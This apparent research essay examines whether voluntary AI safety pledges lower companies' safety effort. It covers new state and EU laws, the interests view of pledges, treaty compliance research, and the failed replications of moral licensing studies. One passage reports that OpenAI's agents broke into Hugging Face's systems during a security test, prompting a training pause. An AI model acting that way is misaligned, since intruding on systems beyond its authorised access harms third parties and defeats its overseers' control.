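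La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic* summarises the duties. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework every year explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. These risks include the death or serious injury of at least 50 people and damage above $1 billion. Developers must also publish a report before releasing or modifying a frontier model (one trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing power) and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. A company that does not follow its own framework can be fined, whereas under the Seoul commitments it risked at most embarrassment.

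New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish and follow a framework, review it at least once a year, register with the state and regularly submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. New York has already opened its registration portal, and the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help a state office review the frameworks that companies submit.

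| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours in some cases |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

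Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits of compliance. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank the American Enterprise Institute, finds that the three laws share the same elements of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

In the European Union, the law came before the pledge. The AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, and developers can sign the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show how they meet those duties. Signatories with the most capable models agree to write and follow a safety framework, assess and reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A developer that refuses to sign still has to comply with the Act in another way. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power in August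 2026 to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

These laws support the defenders' account of how a pledge can turn into a duty. They don't show that the pledges increased effort overall, because legislators might have written stricter laws, or acted sooner, if companies had made no pledges.

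### Laws that inherit weak frameworks

Gallagher objects that laws built around company frameworks let companies decide what the frameworks contain and whether they have followed them. Her main example is Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy originally set out detailed conditions under which the company would add safeguards or pause. Anthropic supported SB 53, but just before the law took effect it published a separate, much thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet the legal requirement. This document defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, where no regulator could enforce them, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its central promise to pause.

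Firms A and B from the first section illustrate the incentive. Firm A broke its pledge but spent more on safety because it had made one, while Firm B kept its pledge and spent less. A law that fines companies for breaking their own frameworks would fine only Firm A, and its lawyers would then advise it to promise less next time. The firm might still spend just as much, but its staff and outside critics would have a lower figure to hold it to.

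Independent audits solve only part of this problem. Gallagher notes that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with its compliance framework, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass. Industry also influenced the laws themselves. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after technology companies lobbied.

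Supporters of the laws reply that detailed standards would soon be out of date. Gallagher cites Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI. He says the open-ended wording of SB 53 is arguably a strength because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define best practices. Gallagher accepts that policymakers should probably not write the technical standards, but denies that companies are the only alternative. In American financial reporting, an independent expert body writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees that body, so no company writes the rules for its own audit.

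Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) reply more persuasively in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 is a first step. Companies know the most about their own models, so the law has them design their safety practices and publish the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. Legislators can then use what they learn to write better rules. Singer and colleagues accept that California still needs a stronger system of outside evaluation and enough information about serious incidents.

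This reply works only if legislators return to the subject, and so far they have. New York set a much shorter deadline than California for incident reports and a higher fine for repeat violations, and Illinois added audits. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. If enacted, standards set by the state would address Gallagher's main complaint, because companies could no longer satisfy the law with whatever they chose to write.

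Congress could also undo the state laws. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. If Congress agreed, the frameworks would again be voluntary promises in the United States, and only companies that also operate in Europe would be legally required to have them.

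## The case that interests explain weak follow-through without any licensing

On the interests view, unlike the first two, signing a pledge has little effect on how much a company does for safety. Companies weigh the cost of a safety measure against the customers, reputation and regulatory goodwill it brings, and they reach much the same decision whether or not they have signed.

On the interests view, a company that skimps on testing after signing would have skimped anyway. The signers in Hong and colleagues' model also weigh their rewards, but the model still describes licensing, because a good deed in public makes good conduct in private less rewarding and so lowers effort.

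### Statements that bind nobody

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it or by ignoring it later. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, comes close. The signers "believe" that each company "should" adopt internal controls and outside audits. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that a government lawyer would strike both words from a binding agreement, because nobody could show that a company had broken a commitment worded that way. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to set standards.

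According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the companies already take some of the accord's measures in some form, or had promised them before. So on the interests view, the accord should barely change their effort.

Companies can also adopt a policy on paper while daily work goes on as before, which sociologists call decoupling. One of the 2023 White House commitments was to use "bug bounty" programmes to reward outsiders who report flaws. A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met this commitment but excluded important safety problems, such as tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The 2026 accord leaves similar room for decoupling. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*,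 objects that it lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight.

A narrow bug bounty can look like licensing, but decoupling leaves ordinary safety work at its old level, while licensing pushes it lower.

### Competition between labs

A lab may do too little even if everyone there wants to do more. Suppose two labs each have a new model and must choose whether to test it for another month or release it immediately. The illustrative numbers below are each lab's profit in millions of dollars after subtracting the expected cost of accidents, with Lab A's profit listed first.

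| | Lab B tests | Lab B releases |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A tests | 100, 100 | 60, 120 |
| Lab A releases | 120, 60 | 80, 80 |

Lab A and Lab B each earn 20 more by releasing, whatever the other does. Both therefore release and earn 80 each, although each would earn 100 if both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the comparison drawn in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A promise to test does not change these payoffs by itself. Both labs would test if breaking the promise cost each more than 20, through a fine or lost customers, but they would still release if it cost only 5.

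Some lab leaders describe their position in similar terms. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". He considers regulation the most effective way to slow the race because it also covers companies that will not cooperate voluntarily, according to a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*.

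Competition does not always keep a company from pausing, though. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training, which it did without waiting for its rivals. A defender of the interests view can reply that the breach had made continuing more harmful to OpenAI's interests. That may be true, but the view becomes impossible to refute if its defenders can explain any act of restraint by finding a gain afterwards. Testing it requires stating in advance which interests matter and how much.

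### Promising what one already meant to do

Research on treaties contains a more exact version of the argument. By the 1990s, some scholars had found that states mostly comply with their treaties even though hardly anyone enforces them, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that states choose their treaties, and may choose ones that require little beyond what they would have done anyway.

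They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She counts mistakes at concerts in her district and in a district that made no cuts, finds few in either, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. A high compliance rate is just as difficult to interpret without knowing how hard the promise was to keep.

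They measure difficulty by depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Firm A in the first section promised to spend $10 million more than it would have without signing, so its pledge had a depth of $10 million. Firm B promised less than it would have spent anyway, so its pledge had no depth.

Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% survives if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. Even if retaliation lasts forever, the deepest treaty that survives cuts tariffs by only about 37%.

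Their real examples fit this pattern fairly well. The SALT II arms treaty limited missile launchers but let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%. States made most of their cuts in the ozone-depleting gases covered by the Montreal Protocol before they ratified it. The START treaty is harder for them to explain, since it cut nuclear warheads by 40% without enforcement provisions. They suggest that the collapse of the Soviet Union had already changed what the parties wanted. That is plausible, but it shows how much their argument depends on estimating what would have happened without the treaty.

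The argument from interests would seem to predict near-perfect compliance with AI pledges, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* reports an average score of only 52%. Part of the gap may exist because companies did work they didn't disclose. Lists of commitments also mix promises that require little change with promises that require a lot. Without enforcement, the interests view predicts that companies will keep the promises that match their plans and neglect the expensive ones, so the spread of scores across commitments is more informative than the average.

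### How treaties might still change behaviour

The scholars whom Downs and colleagues criticised blamed states' broken promises on ambiguous wording, a lack of money or expertise, and economic changes that nobody controlled. They concluded that states needed clearer rules, technical help and more openness, and that punishing them would do little good.

From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but ships discharged between three and thirty times the limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and ports could turn away or detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues credit the penalties as well as the transparency. Both arrived together, so their effects can't be separated here, but the case does show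 that a rule about equipment in port is much easier to enforce than one about conduct at sea.

Political scientists later disagreed about the effect of signing itself. States that sign Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty promise not to restrict payments abroad for things such as imports. Beth Simmons had found that signing made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. But von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, showed that the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed. The IMF usually urged states to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions. Once von Stein allowed for hidden differences between signers and non-signers, such as a government's commitment to open markets, her estimate was about 13 points, and she concluded that the promise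 did little by itself.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract states that already intend to comply and still hold them to it later, when breaking it becomes tempting. When they reran von Stein's model without her correction for hidden differences, the estimate rose only from about 13 points to 16, so most of the gap between 13 and 27 came from other choices, such as how each model handled time. They also compared signatories with similar non-signatories and found an effect close to Simmons's original one. The exchange does not settle the size of the effect, but it shows that selection need not explain all compliance.

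Simmons and Hopkins also point out that if a state removes its restrictions because it is preparing to sign a treaty, the early improvement is partly an effect of the treaty. Similarly, an AI company that starts testing its models while it negotiates a pledge will seem, on the day it signs, to have promised only what it already did.

Their main argument applies less well to AI commitments. They expect treaties to constrain governments partly because ratifying one takes political effort and breaking one damages a government's reputation for keeping its word. An AI company's chief executive can sign a vague accord in an afternoon, though a detailed safety framework that takes months to write and that outsiders can check is closer to a treaty.

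### Slackening sincerely and signing strategically

Two companies can do equally little after signing for different reasons. In sincere slackening, managers believe they have done enough and ease off. In strategic signing, they never meant to do more and signed for good publicity or in the hope of preventing a law.

Firm B promised to spend $60 million and spent $65 million, but it would have spent $70 million if it hadn't signed the pledge. Suppose its managers honestly thought they had done their part. Firm C also promised $60 million and spent $65 million, but it never planned to spend more. Outsiders see the same promise and the same spending at both firms. Budgets drafted before the pledge was under discussion would distinguish them, since Firm B's would show $70 million and Firm C's $65 million, but companies rarely publish such documents.

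Campaigners might get Firm B to spend the missing 5 by not asking for such an easy pledge, or by giving its managers independent evidence that the work is unfinished. Neither step would change Firm C's spending, because its managers already know how much they are leaving undone. A fine for breaking the pledge would not change spending at either firm, because both spend more than they promised. A legal minimum of 70 would raise spending at both, so lawmakers who could set and enforce one would not need to know which kind of firm they were regulating.

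Public statements seldom reveal a company's motives. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that readings of Amodei's essay range from a marketing ploy before a share sale to a warning that doesn't go far enough. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. The American Conservative argues that the rules Amodei wants would shut out smaller companies that could not afford to follow them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei went on to propose principles for legislation and list steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. A company would want a law that binds its rivals whether it was caught in a prisoner's dilemma or hoping to keep newcomers out.

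Both motives can also exist in one company. Executives might sign a pledge for strategic reasons, while engineers who know only what was announced come to believe that the company has the problem under control.

### What each view predicts

Staff members' private beliefs about their company's efforts would be especially useful evidence. If licensing explains weak follow-through, they should think current efforts are adequate, or at least excusable, whereas if interests explain it, many should think those efforts are inadequate but feel that competition leaves no choice. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including senior executives, signed a public statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. People who thought voluntary pledges were enough would have had little reason to sign.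 But the signers were self-selected, and a public statement is a poor guide to private belief, particularly among the thousands of employees who did not sign.

The number of signers also matters on the interests view. Downs and colleagues suspect that agreements with many members tend to be shallow, though they admit they don't know whether states face this trade-off between membership and depth. A pledge that only some labs sign could be deeper, but the signers would lose business to labs that didn't sign. Some company frameworks include clauses that relax a safeguard when a rival goes ahead without it, which is one way to limit that loss.

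The table sets out what each view predicts if nothing except the pledge changes.

| | Licensing view | Consistency view | Interests view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort just after signing compared with before | Falls | Rises | Stays about the same; any rise comes before signing |
| Watched against unwatched work | Unwatched work falls below its old level while watched work holds up; if self-image drives licensing, both may fall | Both rise, with watched work rising more if outside pressure matters | Watched work follows what the audience rewards; unwatched work stays at its old level |
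| Universal against selective signing | On the reputation account, selective pledges lower effort and universal ones do not; on the self-image account, easy pledges lower it in both cases | Effort rises in both cases; a universal pledge also sets a standard that others can cite | Universal pledges are shallow; selective ones attract firms that already comply, or give way to competition |
| Effect of enforcement | Effort recovers where inspectors check and may stay low elsewhere | Small, because most signers already try to comply | Large if penalties exceed the gain from cheating; effort falls again when they end |
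| What staff privately believe about current effort | It is adequate, or the lapses are excusable | It must still rise to match the promise | It may well be inadequate, but doing more alone would cost too much |

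## Whether moral licensing survives replication

The main claim behind the licensing view of AI pledges comes from laboratory psychology, where researchers have doubted since at least 2014 that moral licensing is real.

The evidence for moral licensing still looked good in 2015, when *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg) pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an effect of d = 0.31. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. At d = 0.31, someone who has just done a good deed would behave worse than someone who hasn't in about 59% of random pairings, compared with 50% if good deeds had no effect.

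### How publication bias inflates an average

Publication bias arises when positive results are published more often than null ones, and small studies make it worse. Blanken and colleagues' studies had about 81 participants on average. If a researcher splits 81 people into two roughly equal groups, the difference between them has to reach about 0.44 standard deviations to be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. If the true effect is 0.1 standard deviations and journals publish only significant results, every published study that finds licensing will overstate the effect at least fourfold.

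Blanken and colleagues found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) found the same in a later collection of 115 experiments, where published effects averaged 0.26 and unpublished ones 0.02.

Collecting unpublished studies helps, but nobody can find them all, so statisticians also try to estimate what is missing. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, applied two such corrections to data from a 2017 meta-analysis that had reported an effect of 0.32. They first fixed errors in the data, such as an experiment entered twice, with effects of 3.2 and 3.5, when the correct figure was about 0.5. After they also merged results from the same participants, 76 effects remained, with an average of 0.27.

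Their first correction, called PET-PEESE, fits a straight line through the results:

effect = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

The standard error measures how imprecise a study is. For two equal groups, it is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the number of participants. Without publication bias, small and large studies should find similar effects on average, so b₁ should be close to zero. If small studies are published only when they find large effects, b₁ is positive, and b₀ estimates the effect a perfectly precise study would find. Kuper and Bott estimated b₁ at 1.36 and b₀ at −0.05, which gives the following predictions.

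| Participants in the study | Standard error | Effect predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Unlimited | 0 | −0.05 |

The second correction, a three-parameter selection model, estimates the average true effect, how much effects vary between studies, and how likely a non-significant result is to be published, using the values that together best fit the collected results. It gave an average effect of 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.29. The interval for the earlier estimate of −0.05 ran from −0.26 to 0.16, so effects between 0.06 and 0.16 fall within both intervals.

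Either method can give a wrong estimate. PET-PEESE overcorrects if researchers ran small studies when they correctly expected large effects, because small studies would then show larger effects even without publication bias. Kuper and Bott doubt that this happened, since hardly anyone knew in advance which designs would produce strong licensing. The selection model assumes that journals treat results differently on either side of the usual significance threshold, but licensing researchers have sometimes presented results just short of it as support for licensing. When Kuper and Bott moved the threshold to allow for this, the estimate fell from 0.18 to about 0.05 or lower. They had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight, but it suggests that 0.18 is too high.

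Research on ego depletion, the idea that using self-control temporarily leaves people with less of it, also provides a precedent for trusting the more pessimistic correction. A meta-analysis of almost 200 studies put the effect at 0.62. PET-PEESE reduced that estimate to roughly zero, and two large replication projects then found no effect.

### Repeating the original experiments

Corrections can only adjust old data, so several teams have rerun well-known licensing experiments with more people. Many Labs 3, the multi-site replication of Monin and Miller's work, produced the most favourable result. It had more than 3,100 participants and found an effect size of 0.15, about a sixth of the original.

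Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the same work again in a registered report, *Licensing via Credentials*, and found no consistent effect. Reviewers accept the plan for a registered report before anyone collects data, so the researchers have no reason to hunt for a positive result and the journal can't reject a negative one. Chambers (2024), in *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*, confirms that none of the data existed when reviewers accepted the plan.

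Other experiments replicated less well. In 2009, Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin reported that people who wrote about their own good traits gave less to charity and cooperated less. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues, 2014) repeated this with 105 students, 150 students and 940 people online, and found no licensing in any of the three samples. The student samples were large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

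Mazar and Zhong reported in 2010 that people who bought environmentally friendly products then cheated and stole more. Urban and colleagues could not reproduce this in studies that, by Kuper and Bott's count, had 1,274 participants. In Rotella and Barclay's (2020) replication of Conway and Peetz, mentioned earlier, recalling a good deed led people to donate more. According to Ferguson and colleagues, these people gave more even than those who recalled something neutral.

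One success in five is a poor record, but replicators choose which findings to test and may pick ones that already look doubtful. A defender of moral licensing could therefore say that the sound findings remain untested.

### An audit of randomly chosen studies

Donnelly and her co-authors answered this objection by selecting papers at random. They began with 224 articles, taken from the 2015 meta-analysis, the papers that cited it and a 2016 review. Two people checked each article for experiments that were designed to induce licensing and could be run online. About 110 studies from 53 papers qualified. The team put the papers in random order and assigned them to 22 students in a doctoral seminar on open science at Berkeley.

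Each student wrote down the method and analysis in advance, recruited two and a half times as many participants as the original study, and worked with a partner who checked the survey and the calculations. The team left one study out of the totals because its materials had changed meaning over time. Some experiments had two predictions, licensing in one condition and something else in another, and the team counted each as a separate finding, for a total of 25.

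| | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
| Neither | 24% | 72% |

The 8% is two findings, one of which fell just short of the usual standard for significance. If good deeds had no effect, 25 tests would still produce about one significant result by chance, so the audit offers almost no evidence for licensing. Chance is a less likely explanation for the five findings of consistency, though two of them came from a single paper.

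Most of the original studies were too small to reliably detect the effects they reported. The typical study had only a 59% chance of detecting its effect if the published effect size was correct, and an 11% chance if the effect was the size that replications found. With an 11% chance of detection, most results should have been null, but 73% were positive.

The audit's null results don't rule out a small effect. If an original study had 80 participants, its replication had 200, and a sample of 200 would detect a true effect of 0.15 less than one time in five. The replications also pointed in the same direction as the originals 64% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. Defenders can therefore argue that licensing is real but about the size that Many Labs 3 found.

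A small effect could still matter. Suppose the safety budgets of similar companies varied with a standard deviation of $20 million. An effect of 0.15 standard deviations would then lower a signer's budget by $3 million, from the $70 million in the earlier example to $67 million. Across an industry, that loss would be noticeable, although competition or a change in the law could easily outweigh it.

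Donnelly also acknowledges that study materials can become dated. Statements about race that seemed easy to reject in 2011 may have read differently a decade later, and a task that no longer makes people feel virtuous cannot produce a licensing effect. This might explain some failed replications involving prejudice, but it is a much weaker explanation for those involving donations or recycling.

### Whether somebody has to be watching

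Rotella and colleagues offer a more ambitious defence, which would explain both the early successes and the later failures. They suggest that licensing depends on reputation, much as in Hong and colleagues' model, and so needs an onlooker. Psychologists have moved many of their experiments from laboratories to the internet, where participants usually sit alone, and this may have removed the cause of the effect. Rotella and Barclay had already published one of the failed replications, so they had their own result to explain.

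To test it, the team gathered 155 effects from experiments with 21,770 participants. Two coders rated how closely participants were watched in each experiment, and agreed almost perfectly. Participants who were alone counted as unwatched, and those who sat in a room with others fell in the middle. Those who answered directly to an experimenter, or knew that somebody would see their answers, counted as explicitly watched.

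| How closely others watched | Effect before correction | Effect after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Others present | 0.27 | −0.01 |
| Explicitly | 0.65 | 0.51 |

The correction averages 36 statistical models, which differ in whether they include an effect, whether they allow it to vary between studies, and which of nine ways they handle publication bias. It also yields a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit none. For participants who were explicitly watched, the Bayes factor favoured licensing by about nine to one.

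The evidence against licensing in unwatched participants is less clear, because the paper's abstract reports odds of about nine to one against an effect, while its results section reports less than three to one. Whichever odds are right, the effect is close to zero, with the results section giving a corrected estimate of −0.02.

A corrected effect of 0.51 would make licensing a serious concern wherever people watch each other, but this estimate comes from only 11 effects and 546 participants, and its interval runs from 0.00 to 0.79. Rotella and colleagues also tried six other sets of starting assumptions. These gave lower estimates, between 0.22 and 0.47, and under one set the data slightly favoured no effect.

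Those experiments were also very small, with about 50 people each. Two groups of 25 have to differ by about 0.57 to reach significance, which is close to the uncorrected average of 0.65. If small experiments were published only when they succeeded, their average would be about that large even if the true effect were slight. But to get 11 successes by luck alone, researchers would have had to discard a hundred or more failures, which seems unlikely unless they also adjusted their analyses until the results were significant. The correction found only weak signs of publication bias in this group, but 11 small studies provide little data for detecting it.

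Nobody randomly assigned participants to watched and unwatched experiments, either. Different researchers ran them in different years with different tasks, and any of these differences could account for the gap. Rotella and colleagues reply that the watched experiments varied in topic and method, so observation is the main thing they share. They also found that observation still mattered after they controlled for publication status and whether the experiment was online. That makes their explanation more plausible, but they did not rate the studies' quality, and poor methods could inflate effects in the kind of small, face-to-face experiment that counts as watched.

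The corrected results also fit the reputation theory badly. Before correction, the effect rises in steps as people watch more closely, as expected if reputation drives it. After correction, having others in the room makes no difference, and the whole effect appears at the closest level of observation.

Experiments that vary the audience within a single study are better evidence, and they disagree. In Monin and Miller's small third experiment, switching to an experimenter who didn't know about the good deed made almost no difference. According to Ferguson and colleagues, Greene and Low (2014) found licensing only when people expected their later misdeed to stay private, nearly the reverse of what Rotella and colleagues propose. The Wuhan experiment supports a reputational account, but its students earned cash for a good reputation. Ferguson and colleagues also compared experiments in which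 one audience seemed to see both acts with experiments in which a different audience seemed to see each act, and found no reliable difference. This is a weak test, since most of their single-audience experiments probably involved little real scrutiny.

The online audit could have missed an effect that needs an onlooker, because Donnelly's team excluded every study that they could not run online, which would have removed most experiments with a live audience. The audit therefore provides little evidence about watched behavior. But defenders who argue that licensing requires an onlooker must also accept that the many published experiments that found it in people sitting alone were mostly false positives, including much of the work that made the idea famous.

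If the observation result holds, licensing would affect safety work that staff and outside testers can see, as in Hong and colleagues' model, rather than the hidden work that critics of pledges usually worry about.

Even so, watching companies would not necessarily make them behave worse. Rotella and colleagues suggest that people have to try harder to earn a good reputation than to maintain one. Suppose every company would score 50 for safety effort if nobody watched. Under scrutiny, companies that had signed nothing might rise to 60 and signers only to 55. Signing would then lower effort by 5 points, but signers would still do more than they would in private.

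### Doing harm and failing to help

Ferguson and colleagues instead grouped the evidence by what people could do after their good deed. They pooled 217 effects from 31,242 participants. The average licensing effect was 0.25 across the 67 effects where the later act was bad, such as cheating or discriminating. Where the later act was good, they found the pattern described earlier, in which people acted consistently with their first good deed in the foot-in-the-door studies and showed almost no effect elsewhere.

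Donnelly's results fit the same pattern, though so few findings are weak evidence. Her two cases of licensing involved under-reporting income and committing immoral acts, while all five cases of consistency involved charitable giving or the environment.

Bad acts may be more tempting than failing to do good. Cheating brings in money, whereas refusing to donate only saves it, so someone tempted to cheat has more use for an excuse, which a recent good deed can provide. Ferguson and colleagues offer this explanation as speculation, and nobody has yet tested whether licensing grows with the size of the reward.

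Even the 0.25 estimate may be too high. Two corrections for publication bias reduced it to nearly zero: PET-PEESE gave −0.04 and the selection model gave 0.004. Ferguson and colleagues advise against reading such figures as the true effect, but take them as a sign that studies are missing and that the real effect is smaller than 0.25. So licensing is "reliable" for bad acts only in the sense that it appears consistently in the studies researchers could find.

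The credits and credentials accounts, which both predict lapses mainly in grey areas, did no better. Ferguson and colleagues first treated failures to help as the ambiguous cases, because people tend to judge them less harshly than acts of harm. They found no licensing in the conditions where each theory predicts it, but did find it for plainly bad acts in the same domain as the good deed, where the credits account predicts none. They then re-sorted the bad acts by whether the person had a plausible excuse. The licensing that contradicted the credits account disappeared, but the licensing that either theory predicts still did not appear. Rotella and colleagues rated ambiguity on their own scale and found that it made no difference.

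This weakens the initially plausible prediction that signers of pledges would slacken mostly where their commitments are vague. Vague wording still makes a promise easier to evade, but the experiments give no reason to think it strengthens licensing.

Defenders can fairly reply that an average near zero is compatible with substantial licensing in some settings. Outside the foot-in-the-door studies, the effects Ferguson and colleagues analysed averaged 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.27 between studies. If true effects are normally distributed with those values, about 37% of settings would show licensing of at least 0.2, and about 13% would show consistency of at least that size. But this defence is useful only if we can identify the settings where licensing occurs, and most of the proposed answers have failed when researchers tested them across the whole literature.

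### Which kind of act is skimping on safety?

If licensing mainly affects bad acts, the worry about pledges depends on whether people who decide to do less for safety see that as a bad act or only as failing to do a good one. Some of these decisions resemble declining to donate, while others are closer to cheating.

| Safety decision | Closest laboratory act | Average effect in Ferguson and colleagues' data |
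|---|---|---|
| Leaving a safety post unfilled | Not donating or volunteering | 0.03 |
| Cutting a month of testing to launch sooner | Partly withholding effort, partly taking a tempting gain | No close match |
| Telling the public that a test went better than it did | Lying or cheating | 0.25, or about zero after correction |

Most slackening probably belongs in the first row, where the experiments give the least support to the licensing view. Budgets grow more slowly than they might have, a team stays small, or a research project never starts, and none of this requires anyone to do anything wrong.

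Cutting a test short to beat a rival is harder to classify. It is an omission, but it brings in revenue. If bad acts are easier to license because they are tempting, the revenue may matter more than whether the company acted or failed to act. Unlike failing to donate, launching an inadequately tested model also exposes other people to risk.

A pledge can turn an omission into a broken promise, which most people would count as a bad act. A company that skips outside testing, for example, merely fails to do something good unless it had promised the testing. On Ferguson and colleagues' results, the promise would move the decision to skip testing towards the kind that people do sometimes license. But the promise also makes that decision harder to excuse, and licensing experiments seldom ask people to break a promise they have just made. In most of them, the good deed and the later temptation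 are unrelated or share only a broad theme such as prejudice or the environment.

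## Whether firms in other industries slackened after promising

Nearly all the experiments so far tested individuals, but most signers of AI pledges are companies. Companies in other industries have made voluntary promises about pollution and safety for decades, and researchers have compared some of them with companies that made no such promises. Fewer researchers have looked for licensing among employees and executives.

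### How a company could be licensed

Licensing in a company would have to work through its people or its procedures, because the company itself has no feelings about its good deeds. The chief executive is the most obvious route. Whoever signs a pledge usually also has a say over budgets and launch dates. If signing leaves her satisfied that the company has done its part, the whole company may do less.

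The review *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct* gives the example of Kenneth Lay, who ran the energy company Enron before it collapsed in a fraud scandal. Lay gave heavily to charity and became a leading figure in American philanthropy, and the review argues that this earned him moral credit that he later used for misconduct. But Lay might have behaved the same way had he given nothing, and an executive who already planned to mislead investors would have had good reason to buy a reputation for generosity.

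Employees might also feel licensed by her signature if they see the company's good deed as partly their own. If they see it as entirely the employer's, they may instead feel they owe a decent employer honest work.

A company could also slacken without anybody feeling virtuous, because people may come to treat the minimum it promised as the maximum. An engineer can cite her company's promise of two weeks' testing to get that much, but her manager may cite the same promise against her when she thinks a model needs four. A board that has approved a safety policy may stop asking whether the policy is enough.

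Outside pressure may fall too. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe membership of a voluntary programme as insurance, because a company can cite it after an accident as evidence that it was not negligent. The programme also makes companies look alike, so outsiders find it harder to pick out the careless ones. Once pressure eases, managers may spend less than they did before joining. This resembles the reputational licensing in Hong and colleagues' model, and it requires no change in how anyone feels about themselves.

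### Employees whose employer does good

Two experiments tested whether an employer's good works affect how honestly people do their jobs, and they reached opposite conclusions.

List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired more than 1,500 workers for a real job and varied whether the employer advertised its good works (corporate social responsibility). When it did, the share of workers who shirked their main duties was 24% higher in relative terms. List and Momeni think that working for a firm that did good felt like a good deed, which workers took as licence to shirk.

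Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, found that telling workers about their employer's good works made them more honest. They hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks also used by List and Momeni, to make market research calls and report the results. The workers had good reason to think nobody could check their reports, but Burbano and Chiles secretly owned the phone numbers and could see which calls took place. They told some workers about the employer's good works and required some to sign an honour code.

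Workers who heard about the good works misreported 0.65 fewer calls out of five, on average, than those who did not. Signing the honour code reduced misreporting by a similar amount, 0.54 calls. For workers who had already heard about the good works, adding the code made little difference. But neither measure stopped workers from falsely claiming bonuses.

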